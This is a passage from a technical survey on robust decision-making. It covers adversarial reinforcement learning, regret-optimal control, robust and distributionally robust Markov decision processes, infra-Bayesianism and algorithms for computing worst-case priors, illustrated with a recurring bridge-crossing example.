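In robot training, some designers apply random forces at every step instead of drawing the simulator's parameters once per episode, as Muratore and colleagues report. Changing the parameters at every step can produce impossible physics. For example, if stacked cubes change size while staying in place, they lose contact or overlap. An adversary that acts at every step therefore usually controls forces, while a prior over environments usually covers quantities such as mass and friction.

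### Regret in control

The standard H∞ payoff is cost, so it has the weakness of utility in the flood example: a disturbance can dominate the design even when nobody could have avoided most of the damage. Regret-optimal control replaces the cost with regret. The designer minimises

$$\max_{w}\frac{J(u,w)-\min_{u'}J(u',w)}{\sum_t\|w_t\|^2},$$

where $u'$ can be any sequence of control moves, including one chosen with full knowledge of the future disturbances. In the one-dimensional example, someone with that knowledge can cancel a constant push before it has any effect, at a cost of 1 per unit of energy. Against a push that alternates in direction, the same person pays only 0.2 by letting most of the pushes cancel each other out. The H∞ controller with a gain of 1 pays 2 in both cases, so its regret is 1 for the constant push and 1.8 for the alternating one.

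The ordinary gain of 0.618 has a worst-case regret of 2.62. The best constant gain, about 0.88, reduces this to 1.48, and a controller that also keeps track of earlier disturbances can reduce it to 1.37. Regret-optimal control thus has the same kind of payoff as the regret game over priors, but nature still chooses disturbances rather than environments. Its benchmark is also stricter, because the informed controller knows every future disturbance, while the informed traveller in the bridge problem knows only how likely a bridge is to hold.

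Karapetyan and colleagues bound the regret of the H∞ controller. They limit the disturbance's total energy to 1 and consider starting states from which nature's worst sequence uses all of it. If $\Delta w$ is the difference between the actual disturbance and that worst sequence, the regret is at most $k_1\|\Delta w\|+k_2\|\Delta w\|^2$, where the constants depend on the system. They compare this with a controller that treats a forecast of the disturbances as certain. That controller's bound contains only the squared forecast error, and it is lower when the forecast error and $\Delta w$ are equally large. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the forecasting controller has less regret in a particular case, but they are consistent with earlier experiments in which controllers that updated online outperformed the H∞ controller.

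### Opponents that learn to push

The Riccati equations require a linear model, but most robots are nonlinear. In the early 2000s Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya turned the H∞ game into a learning problem, in which one agent learns to control a system while another learns to disturb it. They tested this approach on an inverted pendulum. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues used neural networks for both players, applied the method to simulated robots, and called it robust adversarial reinforcement learning. The two networks take turns training, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.

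Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* why a single trained adversary can be a poor substitute for nature. In their example, a robot walks east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on the north wind, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall when the wind comes from the south or stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's force doesn't solve the problem, because rapid random gusts largely cancel out, unlike a steady wind from an unknown side.

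In the one-round game above, an agent that trains only against a push of 1 learns to respond with −0.5. If the push is then −1, its cost is 2.5, compared with 1 for an agent that does nothing. Alternating between training the two players may not help, since each may keep switching in response to the other.

Vinitsky and colleagues train a population of adversaries and pick one at random for each episode. If the agent learns to exploit one, another can improve by pushing in a direction the agent has neglected. Training against a population consistently made three simulated robots more robust to changes in mass and friction, but training against a single adversary did not do so consistently. The population did about as well as domain randomisation. Because the chosen adversary stays the same throughout an episode, the population is in effect a prior over environments, and an agent with enough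 memory could learn which adversary it is facing. The method therefore moves robust control closer to the game over priors.

*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) returns to the H∞ game. It trains a controller and an adversary as simultaneous players and applies the method to a four-rotor drone. Both players use deterministic policies that depend on the current state. For linear systems, a saddle point of this game gives an H∞ controller under certain conditions. A nonlinear system may have no saddle point in deterministic policies, and training can then run into the problem that Vinitsky and colleagues describe.

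*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) stays with linear systems and seeks the saddle-point policies without a critic, the estimate of future costs that many learning methods maintain alongside the policy. It assumes that the designer has chosen a $\gamma$ above the lowest feasible level. For a known linear system, the designer can check this with a Riccati equation, but no comparable formula exists for a neural network controlling a robot. In Vinitsky and colleagues' method, the designer has to tune the adversary's strength. If the adversary is too weak, the agent learns little about disturbances, and if it is too strong, there may be no policy that can withstand it.

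## Deciding when nature moves and what the agent can still learn

An agent can learn from its observations if nature fixes the environment beforehand, as in the game over priors, but not if nature can choose again freely at every step, as in H∞ control. Designers can often model the same problem either way, and the timing can change the best policy even if the limits on nature stay the same.

Suppose the traveller knows only that the probability of a sound bridge is between 0.4 and 0.6. As before, the traveller can inspect the bridge at a loss of 1 unit of utility. If nature chooses once, before the inspection, it sets the probability to 0.4. Crossing without inspecting then has an expected utility of 4. A traveller who inspects gets 9 if the bridge is sound and 2 if it is weak, for an expected utility of $0.4\times9+0.6\times2=4.8$, so the traveller should inspect.

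Now suppose nature redraws the bridge's condition after the inspection, again with any probability of soundness between 0.4 and 0.6. Whatever the traveller saw, that probability may now be only 0.4. Crossing after an inspection is then worth $4-1=3$, and taking the detour after one is worth 2. The traveller should therefore cross without inspecting, which is worth 4.

In intermediate cases, nature can redraw the bridge only with probability $q$. Inspecting is then worth $4.8-2.4q$ as long as $q$ is below 0.75, and it beats crossing without inspecting when $q$ is below one third. So a designer who isn't sure that the environment stays fixed can still have a reason to let the agent gather information.

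### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model for a nature that keeps choosing is the robust Markov decision process. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces it to the 1970s. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the theory that most later research builds on. The model has the usual states, actions and rewards, but each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ of possible transition distributions instead of just one. The agent maximises its expected reward under nature's worst choice from these sets.

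With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the best worst-case value from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

To solve it, the designer starts with any guess for $V$. For each state and action, the program finds the worst distribution given that guess, then picks the best action in each state. This produces a new guess, and each repetition shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The program doesn't have to search the tree of histories that makes Bayes-optimal policies so hard to compute.

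The redrawn bridge fits this model. An inspection moves the traveller to a new state, such as "has seen a sound bridge", and in that state the probability that the bridge holds can still be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Why the equation needs rectangularity

The equation finds nature's worst choice in each state separately. This is correct only if the sets are rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others.

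Suppose a traveller in fog is equally likely to arrive at an upper or a lower bridge. Exactly one of them is sound, and nature chooses which. The traveller can take a detour worth 3 at either bridge, but crossing whichever bridge appears earns 5 on average, whatever nature chose. Solving the Bellman equation leads to the detour at both bridges, with a value of 3, because the worst case at each bridge is that this bridge is the weak one. Only one bridge is weak, so these two worst cases can't both be true.

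If $U_1(\theta)$ and $U_2(\theta)$ are the values of crossing at the two bridges when nature chooses $\theta$, the calculation has replaced the left side of

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\tfrac12U_1(\theta)+\tfrac12U_2(\theta)\Big\}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\min_\theta U_1(\theta)+\tfrac12\min_\theta U_2(\theta)$$

with the right side. Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 0. The two are equal whenever nature can choose the two terms separately.

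Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess player with a set of models of an opponent. Under rectangularity, the player prepares for the worst model at each position separately, although no single opponent could play in all those ways in the same game.

Some sets are rectangular across states but link the actions within a state. Suppose a traveller can cross one of two bridges, exactly one of which is sound, or take a detour worth 3. If nature may choose separately for each action, it can make both bridges weak, and the traveller takes the detour. If nature has to leave one bridge sound, the traveller can pick a bridge by tossing a coin and earn 5 on average. The Bellman equation still works for such state-wise sets, but the agent must choose a probability for each action before nature responds.

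| Ambiguity set | What nature can choose separately | Optimal policy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | The transitions for each state and action | Some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal | Repeated use of the Bellman equation |
| State-wise rectangular | The transitions for each state, with links between its actions | Some memoryless policy is optimal, but it may have to randomise | The same method, with a harder problem to solve in each state |
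| Non-rectangular | Nothing, in general | May have to randomise and use the history | NP-hard in general, even for evaluating a given policy |

NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time as they grow. Ho and colleagues credit the hardness result to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013). That paper uses an observed history of the process to build a confidence region for the transition probabilities, so that the robust policy comes with a probabilistic guarantee.

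The state-wise case used to be slow to solve because it relied on general-purpose solvers. For sets that give nature a single budget for distorting all the actions in a state, Ho and colleagues reduce the problem in each state to a few simple projections. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver, and often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary decision process. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer the more cautious state-action sets.

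Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Julien Grand-Clément and colleagues that the two rectangular structures are essentially the only ones for which a Bellman equation works whatever the rewards are. Some sets with a more specific form are also tractable, such as those in which a few underlying factors drive all the transition probabilities. These factor sets suit problems where one hidden cause affects many states, such as a wet winter that could weaken every bridge in the district at once.

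### When the agent can learn and nature can't adapt

Rectangularity alone doesn't determine whether learning is useful. Suppose the traveller faces the same pair of neighbouring bridges on ten consecutive days and loses only that day's reward after a fall. If nature can swap the bridges every night, the traveller earns an average of 5 a day, for a total of 50. If nature chooses only once, before the first day, the first day's result shows which bridge is sound. The traveller earns an average of 5 on the first day and 10 on each of the other nine, for a total of 95. The robust Bellman equation gives 50 in both cases because its solution uses only the present state, not the evidence from earlier days.

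Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in 36 cases. The cases differ in whether the agent and nature can each use the whole history, the state and the time, or the state alone. They also differ in the kind of rectangular set and in whether the agent may randomise. The Bellman equation gives the right value in 31 cases. In the other five, the agent can adapt to more information than nature can. Wang and colleagues found their counterexamples by treating the agent as a learner in a bandit problem, since the equation fails when the agent can learn something useful about nature.

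It also matters whether the set includes blends of nature's options. In the example, nature has two options, left sound or right sound. Suppose it may also choose any blend of the two, in which the left bridge holds with probability $h$ each day and the right one with probability $1-h$. Nature can then fix $h$ at one half. The traveller may learn the value of $h$, but this doesn't help in choosing a bridge, because both are equally likely to hold. The total is 50 again, and the Bellman equation is correct. Wang and colleagues prove that the equation is correct for all state-wise sets that contain all such blends, provided that the agent may randomise.

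With state-action sets, the equation is always correct because the worst environment doesn't depend on what the agent does. In the example of the neighbouring bridges, nature would make both weak. A learning agent could confirm this, but it would take the detour either way.

Wang and colleagues construct a learning policy for an agent that has memory and faces a fixed nature. The policy's value comes close to the best possible as the effective horizon grows. They recommend deciding when nature moves based on the real system. If the system is an ordinary Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities, nature should choose once. If hidden variables affect the system, its behaviour will seem to depend on the history, so it is safer to let nature use the history too. Nature may then be stronger than anything the agent will meet, which makes the policy too cautious.

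### Distributionally robust decision processes

A robust Markov decision process specifies which transition probabilities are possible but not how likely they are, whereas a Bayesian model also assigns them a probability distribution. In 2012 Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proposed a model in between, in which the transition probabilities are random and their distribution is unknown but belongs to an ambiguity set.

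Their sets consist of statements held with increasing confidence. The traveller might be 90% sure that a bridge holds with probability at least 0.5, and certain that it holds with probability at least 0.2. The worst distribution consistent with both statements gives an average probability of $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.2=0.47$, so crossing is worth 4.7. A robust process would use only the statement that is certain, which makes crossing worth 2 and the detour the better choice. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) adds information about means and variances and allows separate clusters of likely values. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) extends the method to Wasserstein sets and to combinations of distances and moments.

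The solution method relies on a lemma from Xu and Mannor. If the transition probabilities in different states are independent and the agent visits each state at most once, the expected reward of any policy depends only on the average transition probabilities. We can therefore treat nature as choosing these averages directly, which turns the problem into a robust Markov decision process that the designer can solve backwards from the last round.

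Under the lemma, the agent also gains nothing from learning. Independence means evidence from one state carries no information about another, and the agent never returns to a state to use what it learned there. Yu and Xu therefore treat each visit as one to a new state with freshly drawn probabilities. They acknowledge that a version in which nature chooses once is statistically more attractive, but say it is hard to solve.

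Redrawing the bridge between crossings can change the traveller's decision. In the earlier case, half of all bridges always hold, half never do, and the traveller must cross twice for the reward. The attempt is worth 5 if both crossings use the same bridge, but only 2.5, less than the detour, if nature redraws the bridge in between. The average probability of holding is the same either way, so the average alone doesn't determine the attempt's value once the traveller can return to the same bridge.

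Like the game over priors, these models let nature choose a distribution over environments. But they no longer correspond to Bayesian learning when they assume that states are independent and that nature draws again at every visit. A designer who wants the agent to learn about a fixed environment therefore can't use their solution method, even though the problem's formulation looks the same.

### Adding Bayesian learning to a robust agent

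Another disadvantage of a robust process with fixed sets is that the agent is as cautious after 10,000 observations as it was at the start. Petrik and Russell's Bayesian sets use data, but only a batch collected beforehand. Derman and colleagues wanted an agent that keeps learning as it acts and can also cope if the environment changes.

Their agent starts with an independent Dirichlet prior for each state and action. After each episode, it updates the posterior and lets nature choose transition probabilities within a fixed distance of the posterior mean. The set therefore moves as data arrive but doesn't shrink. The agent calculates a robust value $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each action, and then chooses the action with the highest

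$$\hat Q(s,a)+\zeta_a\sqrt{w(s,a)},$$

where $\zeta_a$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and $w(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the posterior variance of the robust value. This limit is large for actions whose consequences the agent has seldom seen, and Derman and colleagues show that an equation of the Bellman type determines it. The random term makes the agent occasionally try actions that a purely robust agent would avoid.

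Recomputing the sets is too slow for large problems, so their neural-network version keeps a fixed, finite set of models and adds only the random term. They compared it with an ordinary network agent, a robust one, and one that explores in a similar way without being robust. In one test, a simulated rover has 200 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid, and each move towards the goal can fail, with a nominal probability of 0.005. The robust agent never reached the goal, even at the nominal probability. The exploring agent did well at that probability, but did worse than the robust agent when the failure probability was above 0.2. Their agent, which combines robustness with exploration, reached the goal at the nominal probability and lost less reward as failures became more common.

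In another test, agents were learning to balance a pole on a cart when the pole's length jumped from 0.75 to 1.25. The combined agent had learned more slowly at first, but it recovered and reached the maximum reward. The robust agent never returned to its earlier level.

The choice of set explains part of this advantage. For the rover, Derman and colleagues built the robust agent's set from 15 failure probabilities sampled between 0 and 1. If the sampling was uniform, the largest would be about 0.94 on average. Staying away from the goal is a sensible response to such a set, and a narrower set would have produced a less cautious robust agent for comparison. Derman and colleagues also note that the neural-network version breaks several assumptions of their theory, including that the agent never returns to a state under the worst-case transitions. The results are therefore evidence that exploration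 helps in these tasks, but they carry no worst-case guarantee.

### Plans that stop looking optimal

Learning causes a further difficulty when the agent holds a set of priors. In the fog example, the traveller sets out planning to cross whichever bridge appears, which is worth 5 under every prior. Suppose the traveller arrives at the upper bridge. The fog is independent of the bridges' condition, so updating does not change the priors, and one of them still assigns probability 1 to the upper bridge being weak. The worst-case value of crossing is now 0, so the traveller prefers the detour. The same reasoning applies at the lower bridge. A traveller who reconsiders on arrival therefore always takes the detour and earns 3, although the original plan was worth 5 and nothing unexpected has happened.

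This is called dynamic inconsistency. It can't happen to an agent with a single prior, because the value of a plan is the average of its values after each possible observation, so improving the plan after one observation improves the whole plan. With a set of priors, nature's worst choice can depend on the observation. The traveller fears that whichever bridge they reach is the weak one, although in the original calculation only one of the two could be weak.

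The simplest remedy is to commit to the original plan. The maximin problem over priors already assumes this, since its solution is a complete history-dependent policy chosen before the agent acts. Commitment is natural if the designer trains a policy in advance and then leaves it unchanged, but less so for an agent that replans after each observation, which would depart from the policy that the guarantee covers.

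Another remedy, proposed by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider in 2003, is to make the set of priors itself rectangular. Nature may then take the probabilities of the next observation from one prior in the set and the beliefs after each observation from others. In the fog, this lets nature ensure that the traveller always arrives at the weak bridge. Crossing has a worst-case value of 0 from the start, so the traveller plans to take the detour and sticks to it. The plan is now consistent, but its guaranteed value has fallen from 5 to 3.

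An agent can still learn when its set of priors is rectangular. In the inspection example with a single choice by nature, an inspection reveals the truth under every prior, and the probability of a good result ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Combining parts of different priors gives no prior outside the set, so the set is rectangular, and inspecting is still worth 4.8. A robust Markov decision process prevents learning if its sets depend only on a physical state that omits what the agent has observed. Including the agent's belief in the state avoids this problem.

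Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, study an agent that doesn't know which of several tasks it faces. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' theorem at each step, and nature may then distort the updated belief within a set around it, choosing each distortion independently of the others. This assumption, which they call b-rectangularity, gives them a Bellman equation over states and beliefs. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car that treats every human driver as aggressive, whatever it has just observed, and blocks traffic while it waits for a clear road.

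Xu and colleagues also sort similar tasks into groups and let nature distort only the belief about the group. Nature then can't single out the worst task within a group, so the policy can be less cautious. In simulated control tasks and a football game, their agents coped better with errors in the belief than agents trained by standard robust methods. As with any set built around an estimate, this protection depends on the belief being roughly right.

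Another approach is to rebuild the ambiguity set around the posterior as data arrive. Liang, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity*, study an investor who learns the average growth rates of shares from their prices. Nature can shift the investor's current estimate by a limited amount, and the limit tightens over time. Rebuilding the set doesn't by itself remove the inconsistency. If the limit applies to an average over all possible price histories, nature can introduce a large error after some histories and offset it with small errors after others. Once the investor knows which history has occurred, a different error may be the worst.

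Liang and colleagues therefore restate the limit so that it applies separately to each market condition the investor can observe. This lets them derive a continuous-time counterpart of the robust Bellman equation for the value of the investment and the best strategy. They contrast this with a 2025 model by Jose Blanchet and colleagues, in which nature distorts the prior once and the investor commits to a strategy.

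Suppose that, in the fog, the nominal belief is 50/50 and nature may shift it by 0.1 after the traveller arrives. Crossing is then worth 4 at either bridge, so the traveller crosses and never has a reason to change the plan. The guarantee is 4 instead of the 5 available with commitment, because nature can now make whichever bridge the traveller reaches the less reliable one.

### Infra-Bayesianism

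Another option is to keep the original set of priors and change how the agent updates it. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that does this. They developed it for agents whose world is too complex for any of their models to describe completely, partly because it contains the agents themselves and others like them.

A hypothesis in this theory can describe some features of the world and leave the rest to nature. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats each hypothesis as a set of choices available to an adversarial environment. One hypothesis might be that the bridge holds with a probability of at least 0.7 every day, and another that the probability is at least 0.2. Within either limit, nature can choose a new probability each day. The agent can't learn what nature will do tomorrow, but repeated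 falls are evidence against the first hypothesis. The agent's regret is measured against the value that the true hypothesis guarantees, which is 7 a day under the first hypothesis and 3 (from the detour) under the second. The agent can therefore learn even if nature moves at every step, because it is learning the limit on nature's choices.

To update without dynamic inconsistency, the agent keeps a record of what the plan would have earned after observations that didn't occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the basic object as a probability distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. It assigns a plan with reward $f$ the value

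$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b,$$

and the agent judges the plan by the lowest value in its set. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of each distribution that agrees with it. The expected reward from the discarded part goes into the offset.

In the fog, the traveller had a one-half probability of arriving at the upper bridge, so $\lambda=0.5$. The traveller had also planned to cross at the lower bridge. That missed part of the plan would have contributed $0.5\times10=5$ if the lower bridge is the sound one, and nothing otherwise.

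| Choice at the upper bridge | Value if the upper bridge is sound | Value if the lower bridge is sound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | $5+0=5$ | $0+5=5$ | 5 |
| Detour | $1.5+0=1.5$ | $1.5+5=6.5$ | 1.5 |

The traveller still prefers to cross, as planned, and a final rescaling doesn't change the ranking. But the update depends on the plan. If the traveller had planned to take the detour at the lower bridge, both offsets would be 1.5, and the detour would be the better choice at the upper bridge as well. The agent therefore has to find a good plan before the rule can preserve it.

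Infra-Bayesian theory overlaps with robust decision processes. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers "supra-MDPs", which replace each transition distribution with a set of distributions. With discounting over an infinite horizon, a supra-MDP has a stationary optimal policy, much like a rectangular robust process. The sequence also treats problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy, which the standard robust model doesn't cover.

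### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which handles problems with no changing state, such as bandits. The agent stores the corner points of its set, computes the worst-case value of each policy on a list of candidates, and picks the one whose worst case is best. In four ordinary two-armed bandits with a single prior, its choices matched those of a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

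They then tested it on a bandit whose reward probabilities nature may change at every step. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison each had a prior concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range, and some of these priors led them to pick the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has a worst-case regret of 0.3 per round, which is not the minimum, since choosing the second arm with probability 5/8 reduces it to about 0.19.

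Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the player will leave behind a transparent box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. It had nothing to learn, because it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. Any method that scores whole policies with this information would choose the same way.

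The most informative experiment has a safe world and a risky one. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In the risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over the arms but no prior over which world it is in. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

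| Actual probability of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large losses of a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe for each pull of the trapped arm. In a typical safe run, the agent therefore chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Each of those choices lost 0.4, whereas pulling the trapped arm in a risky world loses 9.6 on average. Ignoring any value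 of exploring, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid the trapped arm if the probability of a risky world were above 4%. A moderately cautious prior would have been enough to prevent the failure in the third row.

The experiment also doesn't distinguish infra-Bayesianism from the simpler maximin game. Every policy does at least as well in the safe world as in the risky one, so the worst-case prior for utility puts all its weight on the risky world and leads to the same caution. A problem like the fog, where updating each prior separately leads the agent away from its plan, would test the new update rule better. Aryal and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds, and they leave decisions with several steps to future work.

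Irreversible mistakes are a problem for every approach that relies on learning. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the best possible outcome forever, and any other first move leads to the worst. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after it is too late to act on that information. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when such traps are possible.

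## Computing a worst-case prior and a policy against it

The choice of method depends mainly on how many environments there are and whether a program can compute a Bayes-optimal policy. If there are few environments and the horizon is short, the designer can find the worst-case prior as precisely as needed. In larger problems, the designer has to improve the policy and the prior together in small steps, and the guarantees are weaker.

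### Cutting away priors that can't be the worst

For a finite model class, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cutting-plane method. It requires a program that finds a Bayes-optimal policy for any prior and calculates that policy's regret in each environment. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose a prior $\beta_t$ near the centre of the region that may still contain the worst one.
2. Compute a Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_t$ for it.
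3. Discard every prior $\beta$ under which $\pi_t$ has a lower Bayesian regret than it has under $\beta_t$.

The last step never removes the worst-case prior, because for every discarded $\beta$

$$\min_{\pi}L(\pi,\beta)\le L(\pi_t,\beta)<L(\pi_t,\beta_t)=\min_{\pi}L(\pi,\beta_t).$$

A fixed policy's Bayesian regret is linear in the prior, so each cut is a straight one through $\beta_t$. For the bridge without inspection, the region starts as the interval from 0 to 1 for the probability $p$ that the bridge is sound:

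| Prior tried | Best response | Its Bayesian regret | Priors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$ | Cross | 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| $p=0.25$ | Detour | 1.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| $p=0.375$ | Cross | 1.875 | 0.25 to 0.375 |

At $p = 0.5$ the best response is to cross. The regret of crossing, $3(1-p)$, falls as $p$ rises, so no prior above 0.5 can be the worst. At $p = 0.25$ the best response is the detour, whose regret, $7p$, falls as $p$ falls, which rules out every prior below 0.25. Halving the interval ten times leaves one less than 0.001 wide that contains the answer, 0.3.

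With more environments, the program estimates the centre by random sampling, and each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. A prior over 16 environments has 15 free weights. Halving the range of every weight would reduce the volume by a factor of $2^{15}$, which takes 26 cuts at that rate. This is a modest number, but each cut needs a new Bayes-optimal policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues limited the horizon to five rounds so they could compute these policies exactly. If the program's policies are only within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every prior, the method can still find a prior under which the lowest regret any policy can achieve is within $\varepsilon$ of the value.

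The method returns a prior and a best response to it, but that response may not be the minimax policy. To get the minimax policy, the designer can solve a small matrix game over the policies the program found. In the bridge example, these policies are crossing and taking the detour after two cuts, and the small game already gives the exact solution found earlier.

### Reweighting a list of policies

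Androulakis and Dimitrakakis start from a fixed list of $N$ policies and adjust how often the agent uses each one. Their method, a weighted-majority algorithm, gives every policy a weight of 1 at first. In each round the agent mixes the policies in proportion to their weights, and nature replies with the prior $\beta_k$ that is worst for this mixture. The program then updates every weight:

$$w_{k+1}(\pi)=\big(1+\ell\,U(\pi,\beta_k)\big)\,w_k(\pi),$$

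where $\ell$ is a learning rate of at most 0.5 and the designer has scaled utilities to lie between −1 and 1.

The same update works for regret if the payoff is minus the regret, suitably scaled. Suppose crossing and the detour start with equal weights. The mixture's regret is 3.5 at a sound bridge and 1.5 at a weak one, so nature picks the sound bridge and the detour loses weight. Once crossing has more than 70% of the weight, nature switches to the weak bridge and crossing loses weight. With a small learning rate, crossing's weight stays close to 70% and nature picks the sound bridge in about 30% of rounds. The average mixture therefore approximates the minimax policy, and the average of nature's choices approximates the worst-case prior.

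After $K$ rounds, the agent's total payoff is at most $2\sqrt{K\log N}$ below that of the best fixed mixture. Because nature chose its best reply in every round, the average mixture guarantees a payoff within $2\sqrt{(\log N)/K}$ of the value. Reducing this gap to 0.01 takes about 280,000 rounds for the 1,024 deterministic memoryless policies in the earlier five-round example, and about 19 million for all $2^{682}$ history-dependent policies. A computer could run 19 million rounds, but no computer can store $2^{682}$ weights.

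Estimating utilities by simulation reduces the calculation but doesn't shorten the list. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also considered testing only some of the policies in each round, but the bound for that method grows linearly with $N$. For an infinite model class, they suggest using a grid of environments. If the true environment differs from a grid point by $\varepsilon$, the error in utility can be as large as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so the grid has to be very fine.

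### Gradient descent-ascent

A policy with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, avoids the list. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeatedly move the parameters in the direction that lowers Bayesian regret fastest, while moving the prior in the direction that raises it fastest. For a finite model class the two gradients are

$$\nabla_{\pi}L(\pi,\beta)=-\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)\,\nabla_{\pi}U(\pi,\mu),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta(\mu)}=R(\pi,\mu).$$

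The first is the usual gradient for improving a policy, averaged over the prior. The second is simply the policy's regret in each environment. With step sizes $\eta_\pi$ and $\eta_\beta$, the updates are

$$\pi\leftarrow\pi-\eta_\pi\nabla_{\pi}L,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\mathcal{P}\big(\beta+\eta_\beta\nabla_{\beta}L\big).$$

Adding regrets to a prior produces weights that no longer sum to 1, so the projection $\mathcal{P}$ replaces them with the nearest valid prior.

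Suppose the traveller crosses half the time, the prior is 50/50 and both step sizes are 0.05. The regrets of 3.5 and 1.5 raise the weights to 0.675 and 0.575, and the projection subtracts 0.125 from each, which leaves 0.55 and 0.45. Meanwhile, the traveller's regret changes at a rate of $3-10p=-2$ per unit of crossing probability, so that probability rises to 0.6.

An infinite model class has too many environments to weight separately, so nature adjusts the parameters of a family of priors, such as the Dirichlet family. The program draws environments from the current prior, estimates the regret in each, and shifts the parameters to make high-regret environments more likely. Worst-case priors in such families can be close to uniform. For a discounted bandit with two arms and independent beta priors, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the worst prior for each arm is about Beta(0.8, 0.8)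 at a discount factor of 0.9. This puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the weight moves towards the middle. In every case the arms have the same prior, so the agent starts with no information about which is best.

The convergence result for this method assumes finitely many environments, a fixed horizon, gradient estimates of limited variance and a softmax policy with separate scores for every history. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Under these assumptions, the policy at a randomly chosen step is, on average, close to a stationary point, where small changes to the scores barely reduce a smoothed version of the worst-case regret. The bound on the number of steps grows with the tenth power of the horizon, so doubling a long horizon multiplies the bound by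 about 1,000.

A stationary point can be far from the best policy. If the traveller crosses 99% of the time, small changes in the scores hardly affect that probability, so the slope of the worst-case regret is only about 0.03, even though the regret is 2.97 and 2.1 is attainable. Kleine Buening and colleagues have no convergence guarantee for Dirichlet priors combined with general parametric policies.

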